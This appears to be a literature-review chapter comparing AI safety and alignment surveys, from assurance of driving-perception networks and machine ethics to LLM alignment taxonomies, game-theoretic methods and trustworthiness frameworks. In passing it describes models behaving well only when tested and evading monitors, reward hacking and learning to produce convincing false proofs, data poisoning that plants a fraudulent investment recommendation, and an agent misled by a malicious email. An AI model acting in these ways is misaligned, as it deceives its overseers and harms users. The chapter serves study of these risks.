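In model learning, developers have to choose a measure that reflects the danger. If 200 of 100,000 test images of pedestrians show a low sun, a detector could miss the pedestrian in half of them and lose only 0.1 percentage points from its overall score. Developers therefore need separate results for low sun. They also need to justify how they balanced missed pedestrians against false alarms.

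For verification, a separate team can test the network on data that the developers did not use in training. A proof of local robustness helps little here because it covers only small changes to an image, while low sun can greatly change nearly every pixel. A more useful test adds realistic glare to a photograph and checks that the detector still finds the same people. The results should also be specific enough to act on. For example, if the team reports that the detector misses people in dark coats with the sun behind them, the developers know which images to collect.

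Ashmore and colleagues expect the deployed network to be wrong occasionally, so the rest of the car must detect wrong outputs and have something to put in their place. A monitor might detect that an image is unlike the training data, after which the car could slow down, rely on radar or hand control to the driver. But a monitor that brakes at every reflection makes rear-end collisions more likely, and a dazzled driver with two seconds' notice may do no better than the camera. A second network is a poor check if it was trained on the same photographs, since it may fail in the same light. The car should also record its inputs so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. If the developers retrain the network, they have to verify it again, because a change that helps in low sun could make it worse at night.

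Nobody can yet supply all of this evidence. In 2019 Ashmore and colleagues listed two central parts of it as open problems: measuring how completely a dataset covers the operating domain, and detecting unfamiliar images in time. In 2024 Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues still found, in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, that the methods in use could not meet the challenges inherent in AI systems.

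### Carrying the methods over to general-purpose models

One argument for using these methods on large language models is that the methods are procedures that do not depend on a particular technology. Engineers have used them on aircraft and nuclear reactors, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several as useful for assessing general-purpose AI. But the procedure starts from a list of hazards, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that it is unclear which hazardous events to identify for the most advanced models. A pedestrian detector can miss someone or report someone who isn't there, whereas a model that writes code, gives medical advice and negotiates contracts can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

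The argument also requires an operating domain. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes domains for general multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of input such as text and images, so that engineers can assess a model for one task without evaluating it on every conceivable task. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a stricter version for agents built on language models. If an agent's plan goes outside its certified domain, a control layer cuts the plan back to the permitted part. No guarantee holds outside the domain, even where the agent is capable of acting. The domain can include rules as well as physical conditions, so a robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor may still have to stay out of it at certain hours.

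*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that no model can be safe in isolation from its use and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. It recommends simpler models for many safety-critical purposes. This objection is strong against certifying a model for every use, but weaker against certifying a single product. A hospital can state an operating domain for an assistant that only schedules appointments, even if the assistant runs on a general model. The model's developer can't do the same, because customers will find uses the developer never considered. The hospital will still have trouble with messages that fall partly outside the operating domain, such as one from a patient who writes that she can't come on Tuesday and that her chest hurts.

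Engineers also need something to verify the model against. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) examines how far verification and validation can extend to language models. It draws on more than 370 references and concludes that the field still lacks methods that are both rigorous and practical. Language models lack a complete specification. Pedestrian detectors do too, but engineers can still test them because people usually agree on whether a clear photograph contains a pedestrian. People may not agree on the right reply to someone who asks whether to leave a marriage. Engineers can still write partial specifications for language models. For example, a bank can require that its assistant never tell one customer another's balance, and can test for that.

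Ullrich and colleagues argue that evidence about a model becomes invalid when a company fine-tunes it, meaning that the company trains the model further for its own task, because fine-tuning changes the model's internal numbers. For fine-tuned models, they therefore reject the further premise that evidence stays valid when a company builds a model into a product. They consider it impractical to validate a general model first and adapt it afterward. A hospital that fine-tunes a language model would have to gather new evidence about the result, however thoroughly the developer had tested the original.

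Last, the system around the model has to keep the model's errors tolerable. *Assured autonomy* (2025) argues that generative models are trained to produce likely continuations of familiar patterns, and that this training does not enforce hard limits or reliability in rare situations. It quotes Cummings's judgment that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". That is a good reason not to rely on the model alone, but Ashmore and colleagues already advise against that for much simpler networks. Whether a monitor is enough depends on whether the system has a safe state to fall back on. A car can usually stop, but an agent that has moved half of a company's records to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

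The engineering surveys also treat errors as accidents or as the work of outside attackers. A model with a goal of its own might behave well whenever it recognized a test, so its test results would not be a fair sample of its later behavior. None of the four surveys makes this problem a main category, although Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) put alignment alongside robustness and monitoring in their challenge paper. A safety engineer could treat such a model as an attacker inside the system. The monitor, unlike one that detects low sun, would then have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around it.

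## Value alignment surveys from machine ethics and moral philosophy

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that act ethically. Surveys from this field and from moral philosophy start from the fact that people often disagree about the right answer, which is a difficulty for safety engineers working on language models.

In this tradition, value alignment means making an AI system act in accordance with human values, and part of the task is deciding which values to use and who has the authority to choose them. Following a developer's intent is a narrower aim, because a system could achieve it by defrauding pensioners if its developer wanted that. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to deal with the wishes of a single human operator, and argues that choosing values for everyone else is partly a social and political task.

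### How the surveys classify ethical machines

*Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reviews technical work from leading AI conferences and journals. Its main table lists 20 works in four groups: tools for exploring ethical dilemmas, methods for a single machine, methods for groups that decide together, and ethics for systems that try to influence people. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), by a team of philosophers and computer scientists in Zurich, is larger and more systematic. The team searched eight databases, followed up references and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They included only papers that focused mainly on ethics and gave enough detail for someone to build the system.

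Both surveys use the three main theories of Western moral philosophy. Suppose an elderly man falls, is unhurt, and asks his care robot not to tell his daughter. A robot built on duties (deontological ethics) would apply a rule about keeping confidences, but if another rule required it to report falls, it could not follow both. A robot built on consequences would weigh his distress against the chance that telling her prevents a worse fall. A robot built on virtue ethics would do what an honest and compassionate carer would do, which a person can use as guidance but is very hard to program. Tolmeijer and colleagues listed 15 systems under duty, nine under consequences and none under virtue alone. About a quarter combined theories, for example by following duties and turning to consequences when the duties conflicted.

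They also sorted systems by how the machine acquires its ethics, using a scheme Allen, Smit and Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down design, people write down principles and the machine applies them. Its behavior is predictable, but a principle may lose some of its meaning when it becomes code. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples. Yu and colleagues describe one method that gives a learning agent extra reward for acting as people do. The method assumes that most observed behavior is ethical, so an agent on a road where most drivers speed would learn to speed.

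Hybrid systems combine top-down design with learning. In GenEth, for instance, ethicists describe cases in terms of duties, and a program infers a general principle from their judgments. Most systems in the Zurich survey were top-down, a little under a quarter were hybrids, and about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning.

More than half of the papers on these machines had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. Of the rest, about half reported a test and half a formal proof. Even a successful test could differ greatly from practical use, since only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the others, a person first had to describe the situation in a form the program could use. This leaves out much of the difficulty, because a carer has to notice that a situation raises a moral question before answering it.

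Tolmeijer and colleagues also found no standard for testing a machine's moral behavior comparable to the fact of whether a photograph shows a giraffe. Majority opinion has been wrong, as it was about slavery, experts in ethics disagree, and the law permits most lies. They add that this matters less for everyday tasks, where most people agree on how to behave.

### Why values cannot wait until the engineering is done

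In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel of DeepMind criticizes what he calls the "simple thesis" that engineers can first work out how to align AI with any values and that society can choose the values later.

Gabriel's first reason for doubt is that the training method may favor some values over others. A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximize its total reward, much as act utilitarianism requires people to produce the greatest total happiness. But a right, such as a patient's right to confidentiality, holds even when violating it would do slightly more good overall. Engineers can subtract reward for each violation, but a large enough gain will outweigh any fixed penalty. Other methods impose constraints directly, but someone has to specify the constraints fully in advance, and the agent tends to respect them only approximately.

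The other reason is that engineers can't avoid choosing values by having a machine learn them from people. Someone still has to decide whose behavior to include, and whether to leave out, say, sociopaths. The data would also show only what people do, and people could be mistaken about what they ought to do.

The point about training methods is partly dated. In 2020 Gabriel wrote that handling moral reasons was well beyond most artificial agents, but language models now discuss such reasons fluently. The point about learning from people holds for any technology. Gabriel concludes only that the technical and normative parts are "not fully independent". That rules out leaving the philosophy until last, but engineers can still work on, for example, detecting when a model lies about its actions, which would be useful under almost any set of values.

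Gabriel then compares six things an AI system could align with. The table illustrates them with an example that is not from Gabriel, in which a man who gambles compulsively tells his banking assistant to move "all my money" to his betting account.

| Target | The AI does | What the banking assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Moves everything, including the rent |
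| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | Moves his spare money, which is what he meant |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior shows I prefer | Notices that he bets every Friday and tops up the account unasked |
| Informed preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | Moves only what he would still bet if he understood the odds |
| Interests | What is objectively best for me | Declines to move the money |
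| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Weighs his freedom against the harm to him and his children |

Gabriel finds a fault in each of the first five alignment targets. Instructions can be too literal, and intentions can be foolish or cruel. Behavior is a poor guide because many different sets of preferences could explain it, and people with few opportunities may have learned to want little. A rational, well-informed person may still want to hurt others. Interests are not enough either, since stealing may be in a person's interest.

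Gabriel therefore prefers to align AI with values, in the form of principles that let users direct the system within moral limits. The system would follow people's beliefs about value, so its developers would not need to settle whether objective moral facts exist. Someone still has to choose the principles, and he treats this as a political problem in which people with different beliefs have to find principles they can all regard as fair.

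Other researchers have taken up parts of this argument. *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI adapt to each other, cites Gabriel when it chooses human values as the goal of alignment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of what people value but should not be the goal of alignment.

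### A ladder of goals for large models

*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia, 2023) applies a similar list to large language models. It reduces the list to three levels and links each to a kind of training data.

At the level of instructions, the model learns to carry out many different tasks from examples that pair an instruction with a good output. One collection contains 15 million examples covering 1,836 tasks. At the level of preferences, the model learns to carry out tasks in ways people like, usually from their comparisons of its answers. At the level of values, it learns from stated principles. The survey's examples include the requirement that a model be helpful, honest and harmless, and Constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and use them to create training data.

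Yao and colleagues present these levels as stages of progress, which they compare to a person's education, whereas Gabriel's targets are competing answers to one question. Their reasons for moving from preferences to values are also largely technical. A model has trouble generalizing from a limited number of comparisons, and people's comparisons contradict one another, so the model may behave inconsistently on similar questions. Written principles could make training more efficient and stable.

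These are good reasons for an engineer, but they would apply equally to bad principles. The survey defines human values as a measure of what is good and what ought to be done for "the whole human collective". This definition assumes that a collective view already exists, whereas Gabriel thought people would have to negotiate one.

### Value alignment as a continuing process

*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2026) is the most systematic survey in this tradition. The team, mainly at the University of Bath, wanted a better definition of value alignment because many papers defined it vaguely or not at all.

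The survey used three searches of Scopus, a database of academic publications, for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023. One search covered value alignment and human preferences, another covered virtue ethics and the social contract, and a third covered systems of several agents. The survey reports 734 results, although its counts for the three searches add up to 726. Screening left 128 papers, and their reference lists supplied another 44. One person labeled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, and then in the full text of 85 that dealt with building systems. The labels were not fixed beforehand, and the team grouped them into categories during the work and the categories into six themes.

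| Theme | Some of what the survey found |
|---|---|
| Motives and approaches | The growing autonomy of machines was one of the main worries, and technical work was more common than work on which values to choose |
| Challenges | People struggle to state their values, goals and preferences, and no single ethical theory suits every situation |
| Values | Values vary with context and over time, and most papers aligned only two parties |
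| Cognitive processes | Machines mostly learned values from people, and many then simply took the highest-scoring action |
| Human-agent teaming | People who teach a machine need to see how it has understood them |
| Design and development | Researchers lacked shared test scenarios and seldom ran studies with people |

McKinlay and colleagues conclude that value alignment is a continuing process with two groups of activities. In identification and operationalization, people express their values, reconcile them with other people's and turn them into something a machine can act on. In calibration, people and machines detect and correct misalignment. A project can alternate between the two, because a correction may reveal that the designers forgot a group of users.

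One example is a person who first wants a social media feed to be entertaining and later wants to protect their mental health. If the feed keeps entertaining them, it becomes misaligned even though it hasn't changed. Accounting for such changes is an advantage over definitions that treat alignment as something a developer achieves once. But the definition doesn't give developers a standard for deciding whether to release a model at a given time.

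Only one person coded the papers for themes, so nobody could check whether a second reader would have labeled them the same way. That check matters in ethics, since the three people who classified the ethical theories in the Zurich survey still could not agree on four papers after several rounds. McKinlay and colleagues also left out online forums and most workshops, and their search ended before the surge of research on aligning language models. They say that later work raises the same problems, but they did not survey it systematically. The finding about testing is still hard to dispute. Most evaluations used simulations or theoretical proofs, and only two studies had people examine or work with a system to assess its alignment.

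### Two groups of users and a question about dying

Suppose a health service runs a chatbot in a country where assisted dying is legal. Some users believe that deliberately shortening a life is always wrong, and want the chatbot never to present assisted dying as an option. Others believe that dying people may choose for themselves, and want it to explain every legal option. A woman with terminal cancer asks the chatbot what she can expect and what choices she has.

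Aligning with the developer's intent helps little, since the developer may only want to avoid complaints. A top-down design needs a rule, and the two groups want opposite rules. A bottom-up design would learn from people's judgments, but Tolmeijer and colleagues name euthanasia as a topic on which a whole nation can be roughly divided, so the machine's answer might depend on who supplied the data. Aligning with the woman's interests doesn't help either, because the groups disagree about what her interests are.

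The chatbot could give each user the answer that fits their own values. This works well if the woman has said what she believes. If she hasn't, the chatbot would have to ask or guess, and guessing her religion from her name would be offensive and often wrong. Tailoring the answer also fails if her son belongs to the other group and asks on her behalf.

Gabriel discusses three fair ways of choosing principles when people disagree. The first is to look for principles that people already share, such as human rights. Both groups could probably agree that the chatbot must not pressure anyone to die or deceive them about their illness. But one group would appeal to the right to life and the other to personal freedom, so human rights would not settle whether the chatbot should mention assisted dying.

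Another approach, from the philosopher John Rawls, is to consider what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who could turn out to be either a believer or a patient wanting to die might accept a chatbot that explains assisted dying truthfully when asked but never brings it up first. This seems the most promising compromise, though believers could still object that explaining a grave wrong without condemning it is not neutral.

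The third way is to combine people's views, for example by voting. A vote would make the decision legitimate, but the losing side's values would still matter just as much in their own lives.

Refusing to discuss the subject would not be neutral either, because it would in effect give the first group what it wants. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a machine's decision not to act also has a moral side.

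McKinlay and colleagues accept that a system cannot align with everyone and ask which misalignments people can tolerate. People can tolerate an art program that isn't to their taste, but not a system that gives one group harsher prison sentences. By that standard, a believer who reads an unwelcome but accurate answer to her own question has suffered a fairly small harm. It would be intolerable to steer her toward death, or to hide a legal option from a patient who had no other way to learn of it. The idea of continuing calibration is also useful, because the chatbot should be ready for her to change her mind as the illness progresses. These ideas still don't produce a single answer that both groups would call aligned.

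### From surveys to training methods

Much of the evidence suggests that these surveys seldom lead to methods for training large models. The machines in the Zurich survey mostly used logic and hand-written rules, and their builders rarely published the code. McKinlay and colleagues found that work on which values to choose was mostly high-level and conceptual, and rarely became a procedure that developers could follow. Safety and ethics researchers also work largely separately, and later studies have measured this split.

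Developers now face the surveys' questions directly. Constitutional AI is a hybrid under the 2005 scheme, since people write the principles and the model learns from data based on them. Somebody has to decide what to write about assisted dying in those principles, however much computing power is available. Machine ethics has also moved toward learning, and *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) systematically reviews the field's work on reinforcement learning. McKinlay and colleagues describe a 2025 system that combines language models trained on particular values, weighting their answers by the user's own values. The survey led from Peking University also lists "Ethicality" among its alignment objectives.

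The reply shows that the surveys cover the right questions, but not that the methods came from them. Constitutional AI might well have looked the same without the classification of 48 ethical machines. The surveys are more useful to the people who write a model's principles than to those who design its training.

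## Language-model alignment surveys from Chinese research groups

Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, research groups in China had published several long surveys on aligning language models. These surveys concentrate on how to train a model and how to check the result, whereas machine ethicists had mostly asked which values a machine should have. The broadest is *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which a team led from Peking University posted in October 2023, with co-authors in Britain, the United States and Hong Kong. The team wrote on LessWrong that it wanted to give AI researchers unfamiliar with the subject a place to start.

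### The case for alignment research

The Peking University survey justifies alignment research in three steps. Deep learning systems increasingly affect society and bring serious risks. Misalignment is a significant source of those risks. Alignment research can reduce that part of the risk.

Few people dispute the first step. To support the second, the survey describes misaligned behavior ranging from observed to speculative. In one experiment, for example, language models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated. The survey also lists abilities that make a system more useful and its failures more dangerous. A model that can identify itself as a chatbot can more easily infer what its users want, but it can also find more ways to exploit its reward. In 2025 some of the team wrote a survey of deception, which the original survey lists as a misaligned behavior.

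The third step depends on developers using the methods that researchers invent. A company that wants to test a model for two more months may fear that a competitor will release one first. The survey treats this as a collective action problem that may need national and international rules, so it covers governance as well as training. It treats deliberate misuse as a marginal topic, because a model that helps a blackmailer is still aligned with its user.

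### Four objectives

The survey divides the aim of alignment into robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI assistant to renew prescriptions. The assistant is robust if it still behaves as intended when a patient's message is garbled or someone tries to trick it. It is interpretable if the staff can find out why it refused a renewal, and if the reasons it gives are its real ones. It is controllable if the pharmacist can direct it, correct it and switch it off. It is ethical if it respects social and moral norms, for instance by not treating patients worse because of their names.

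The survey treats helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as too narrow a requirement for a model, and adds controllability and robustness. The additions matter because a model could meet the first three criteria throughout a test and then resist correction, or behave quite differently with unfamiliar users.

RICE does not rank its principles. If a pharmacy's owner tells an AI assistant to renew an addictive drug for a patient who clearly misuses it, controllability seems to require the assistant to obey, while ethicality seems to require it to refuse. The survey's definition of controllability removes part of this conflict because it is mainly about human oversight and intervention, so the assistant could refuse the renewal and still let the pharmacist switch it off.

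But the definition also includes corrigibility, and a fully corrigible assistant would let its owner retrain it to approve every renewal. The survey describes the four principles as intermediate objectives, so a developer still has to decide which one to prioritize when they conflict.

### Forward and backward alignment

The survey sorts methods by their place in a cycle. In forward alignment, developers train a system to meet requirements that specify which properties it should have, in which settings, and how to measure them. In backward alignment, people gather evidence about the system and set rules for its development and use. What they learn changes the requirements for the next round of training. Despite its name, backward alignment also takes place before and during training.

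Each half of the cycle has two areas. The table shows which RICE objectives the survey links most closely to each.

| Area | Half of the cycle | Question | Main objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Forward | How do people judge a system's behavior, and how does it learn from their judgments? | Controllability for most methods, and ethicality too for RLHF |
| Learning under distribution shift | Forward | Does a system stay aligned when its inputs change? | Robustness, and ethicality too when systems learn to cooperate |
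| Assurance | Backward | What evidence shows that a trained system is aligned? | Varies: controllability for tests of extreme risks, ethicality for tests of moral values |
| Governance | Backward | Who makes and enforces the rules? | All four |

The links are informative for the technical areas. For example, they show that several methods for coping with distribution shift serve only robustness. They are less useful for governance, since a law could require any of the four properties.

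The survey divides feedback into labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons. Comparisons are popular because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one, but they don't show how much better the chosen answer is. In an example the survey borrows, action A always yields a value of 1, while action B yields 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. Someone who compares one result of each will prefer A 60% of the time, although B is worth 4 on average. A system that learns from these comparisons may therefore choose the worse action.

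The survey's discussion of distribution shift concerns whether a system will keep following human intentions and values, not whether it will stay competent. It includes shifts that the system itself causes, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes.

Such cases are hard to place in one area. Suppose a video service rewards its recommender for viewing time, and the recommender learns that people watch longer after they become angry about politics. The users' tastes shift, so the problem belongs under distribution shift. But viewing time was also a poor measure of what the users wanted, which is a problem of feedback. This case fits the cycle better than it fits the four areas. Auditors might discover the change in tastes, the service could require that the recommender not cause it, and the developers would then retrain the recommender.

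The team meant the two areas of forward alignment to improve on the distinction between outer and inner alignment. Learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment, and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. The survey reports complaints that researchers use the older terms in different senses and that the division creates unnecessary problems. Its own terms refer to work that people actually do, which makes papers easier to classify. Other safety researchers have since used "forward" and "backward" alignment to sort their own selections of techniques.

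### Harmful but detailed answers

The Peking University team concedes that reward hacking and goal misgeneralization can be hard to tell apart. In its example, a language model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gives a harmful answer in great detail. Such an answer seems to deserve a low reward, so the model appears to have learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who scored answers during training may have had reason to give high marks to anything that looked helpful. In that case, the harmful answer would earn a high reward, and the same behavior would be reward hacking.

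If the scores were wrong, the developers need to change the scorers' instructions; if they were right, the developers need training examples that separate being helpful from being detailed. The records might show which is true if someone scored a similar answer during training. Often nobody did, and the only score comes from the reward model, which estimates it from other cases.

The survey's conclusion uses a mathematical example to show why better scores may be hard to get. A system tries to prove or refute a hypothesis, and a person marks each attempt as acceptable or not. A false proof that convinces the person gets the same mark as a sound one, so training may teach the system to be convincing. The survey suggests richer feedback, such as written comments. Proof-checking software now solves the problem for proofs in a formal language, but nothing comparable exists for legal opinions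 or business plans.

A language model's training text includes countless statements that people dislike being tricked. The survey explains that developers usually build the reward model from such a language model, but that nothing makes the reward model interpret people's choices in light of that text. It may therefore still learn from those choices to reward deceptive proofs.

### From preprint to journal article

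The survey has changed considerably since its first version appeared in October 2023. The first abstract quoted a public statement by AI experts and others that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2024 paper in Chinese by Ji and colleagues kept the quotation in its abstract, but a later English abstract says only that the risks from misalignment grow as systems become more capable. The revised preprint also adds a discussion of questions from a December 2023 conference in Singapore.

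*ACM Computing Surveys* accepted a shorter version in September 2025, under the title *AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey*. This version has 225 references. The preprint cites many more works and has more than 50 pages of text before its reference list, so it is still the better starting point for tracing an obscure method, but the journal version is peer-reviewed.

The preprint can more safely be called contemporary than comprehensive. Its conclusion warns that new frameworks can be out of date within a few years, and the team set up a website that it could keep updating. One reader on LessWrong liked the survey but called it a grab bag. The conclusion accepts that the field is diverse and argues that a common goal, rather than a common method, unites it. That describes the field fairly, but it gives survey writers little help in deciding what to leave out.

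### Surveys for people who build language models

Shen, Jin and seven colleagues at Tianjin University wrote *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) mainly for researchers who were making language models more capable. They hoped to bring these researchers closer to the alignment community, which had developed separately. The two groups can even use the word "alignment" differently. In machine translation, it can mean matching the words of a sentence to those of its translation, so the survey specifies "AI alignment" or "LLM alignment" throughout.

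Their survey keeps the division into outer and inner alignment and adds mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal parts. Another chapter covers attacks on aligned models, including extracting private information, planting hidden triggers (backdoors), and writing inputs that make a model misbehave. The evaluation chapter covers factual accuracy, ethics, toxic language and bias.

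Shen and colleagues criticize earlier reviews of language-model alignment for dealing mainly with outer alignment. Their own survey gives about 11 pages each to outer alignment and evaluation, but only about four to inner alignment. There were fewer results to report on inner alignment because, as they point out, many ideas about it were still theories or thought experiments. They included the topic because they expected it to become important.

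These surveys are less reliable on the field's history. They trace the basic worry to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they could not stop in time. They say that essentially no research followed for decades. The long reference list in Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey suggests otherwise, although a computer scientist might not count much of it as alignment research.

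Shen and colleagues also dispute the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. They find this too general because, they argue, almost all AI models try to do what their creators want. But a model that has learned the wrong goal is not trying to do that, so the definition does not count as aligned the inner alignment failures that they want language-model researchers to study in the Tianjin survey. A better objection would be that nobody can yet say with confidence what a language model is trying to do.

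A survey by Wang and colleagues (2023), which the teaching site DAIR.AI presents as *Survey of Aligned LLMs*, is organized more practically. It covers data, training and evaluation, roughly the order in which a team would do the work. A team that wants a model to answer questions about tenancy law can read about collecting examples, then training on them, then testing the result. The Tianjin survey would help this team less at the start, but more if the model passed every test and later began inventing court cases. The team would then need to ask whether it had rewarded confident answers or whether the model had learned something the rewards were not meant to teach.

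### Life cycles and attacks

By 2025 companies were connecting language models to email, databases and payment systems, and surveys gave more space to security. Kun Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "full-stack" safety in *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*. They draw on more than 800 papers to follow a model through data preparation, pre-training, post-training, deployment and commercial use. They complained that most earlier surveys covered a single stage, such as deployment. Xingjun Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Safety at Scale*, sort the literature by type of model and type of attack, and cover defenses alongside the attacks.

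The life-cycle plan resembles the one Ashmore and colleagues used for machine-learning components in 2019, but a language model has more stages and often more owners. One company may collect the text, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the product. A plan organized by stage shows each company which problems it can prevent.

Someone could plant hundreds of web pages so that any model trained on them will recommend a fraudulent investment fund when a user mentions retirement. A life-cycle survey would cover this under data preparation, even though it does harm only after release. A survey organized by attack would cover it under data poisoning or backdoors, alongside the known defenses. The second kind of survey would probably be more useful to a company that sells the finished chatbot, since the company cannot go back and clean the data.

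Both plans are harder to apply to agents. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* describes surveys of agents as organized around architectures, workflows and deployment problems. For example, an agent that reads a malicious email on Monday, saves a note about it and makes a wrong payment on Thursday has failed in its reading, its memory and its use of tools. The model may not have changed between those days, so its training stages explain little about the failure.

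Classifying risks by type of attack also leaves out unintended goals that a model acquires through ordinary training, because no attacker is involved. A survey organized by life-cycle stage can at least place this problem under post-training, and the Peking University survey treats it as central.

### Alignment as a game

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (August 2026) organizes the field by who interacts with whom. It starts from three difficulties, each with two research directions: people have different preferences, the demands on a system can conflict, and both people and systems change over time.

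One use of game theory is to handle cyclic preferences. Suppose people comparing three answers prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. An ordinary reward model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

The alternative is to treat training as a contest between two policies, a policy being a model's way of choosing answers. If policy π₁ gives answer y₁ to a prompt x and policy π₂ gives y₂, the value of the game to the first player is

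J(π₁, π₂) = E[P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x)] − τ·KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + τ·KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average probability that people prefer the first player's answer. The other terms penalize each policy for moving away from π_ref, the model that training started with. KL measures the distance, and τ sets the size of the penalty. The first player tries to maximize J, and the second tries to minimize it.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy. The survey calls the equilibrium policy aligned. Without the penalties, this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. In the example, a model that always answers A loses two-thirds of the time to one that always answers C. A model that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any rival.

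The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium, and therefore how badly a rival could exploit it. It is the highest score any rival can get against the policy minus the lowest score the policy can get against any rival. The gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 for the model that always answers A, and zero for the mixed policy.

An older method, IPO, also learns directly from comparisons but trains against a fixed opponent, so it gives no guarantee against a stronger one. Newer methods let the model play against versions of itself. Some guarantee only that the average of all the models produced during training approaches the equilibrium. Others guarantee this for the last model, which is more useful because companies normally release that one.

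All these guarantees are relative to the preferences of the people making the comparisons. If those people prefer confident falsehoods to honest doubt, the equilibrium policy will reflect that preference. The survey states that its definition concerns how a policy performs in comparisons and does not assume a hidden measure of what is good. The guarantees are still useful, but they address a narrower problem than what most people mean by alignment.

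The theory is also useful when groups disagree. Suppose a tax office trains a chatbot on ratings from accountants and ordinary taxpayers. The accountants want slightly more technical answers, and find they can get them by giving every plain answer the lowest mark. Averaging the ratings rewards this exaggeration. The survey covers work on rules that give people a reason to report their preferences truthfully. It also covers methods that combine the groups' interests into one measure of welfare, but warns that the outcome depends heavily on the measure chosen.

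The survey divides game-based methods for handling conflicting demands into those where players act in the same round and those where they act in turn. In one method of the first kind, an attacking model writes prompts designed to cause harmful answers while a defending model learns to resist them. Acting in turn suits cases where one side commits first and the other responds. Here the game is often just a good way to produce difficult training examples. The defender becomes safer against the attacks its opponent discovers but may remain vulnerable to attacks that neither model has tried.

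### What the surveys from China have in common

The label "Chinese" fits some of these surveys better than others. The Tianjin survey came entirely from one university, while the Peking University team included people on three continents. Microsoft Research lists *On the Essence and Prospect* among its publications. Three of that survey's ten authors, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, also worked on the Microsoft Research Asia survey that ordered goals from instructions to values, so both surveys have ties to an American company. The game-theoretic survey hardly belongs in the group, since six of its eight institutions are Australian, one is Japanese and only one is in China.

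The surveys' sources are largely Western. Shen and colleagues take their history from Wiener and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their rival definitions from the Americans Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The extinction statement in the first Peking University abstract came from an American nonprofit. That survey's examples of AI legislation include the European Union's AI Act and a proposed American framework, but no Chinese law.

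The surveys also differ in how they organize the field. The Peking University team replaced the division into outer and inner alignment in the same year that the Tianjin team adopted it. Wang and colleagues organized their survey by the stages of alignment work, and *On the Essence and Prospect* concentrates on values. Several surveys are written for readers who know machine learning but are new to alignment, which probably explains their breadth and long introductions. The Australian National University team also explained an unfamiliar field in 2018, so this approach is not unique to the Chinese groups.

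These are also the surveys that their authors chose to publish in English. Reviews written in Chinese for readers in China might use other sources and give more attention to Chinese law. The paper by Ji and colleagues doesn't show whether they do, because it is a shorter version of a survey that first appeared in English.

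## Surveys that divide trustworthiness into dimensions

Other surveys focus on what users can rely on in an AI system. They divide trustworthiness into properties, such as accuracy and protection of private data, with separate tests for each. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the thing people trust. For example, a lawyer may trust a chatbot that invents court cases, even though the chatbot is untrustworthy.

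Researchers disagree about which dimensions trustworthiness includes. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) compiled 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness from research on language models alone.

### From policy lists to tests

Governments have also drawn up such lists. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed seven characteristics in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

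| EU expert group | NIST |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |
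| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |

Both documents include requirements for organizations as well as machines. For example, a company might meet the accountability requirement by naming someone who has to answer for errors, and nobody could confirm this by questioning the model.

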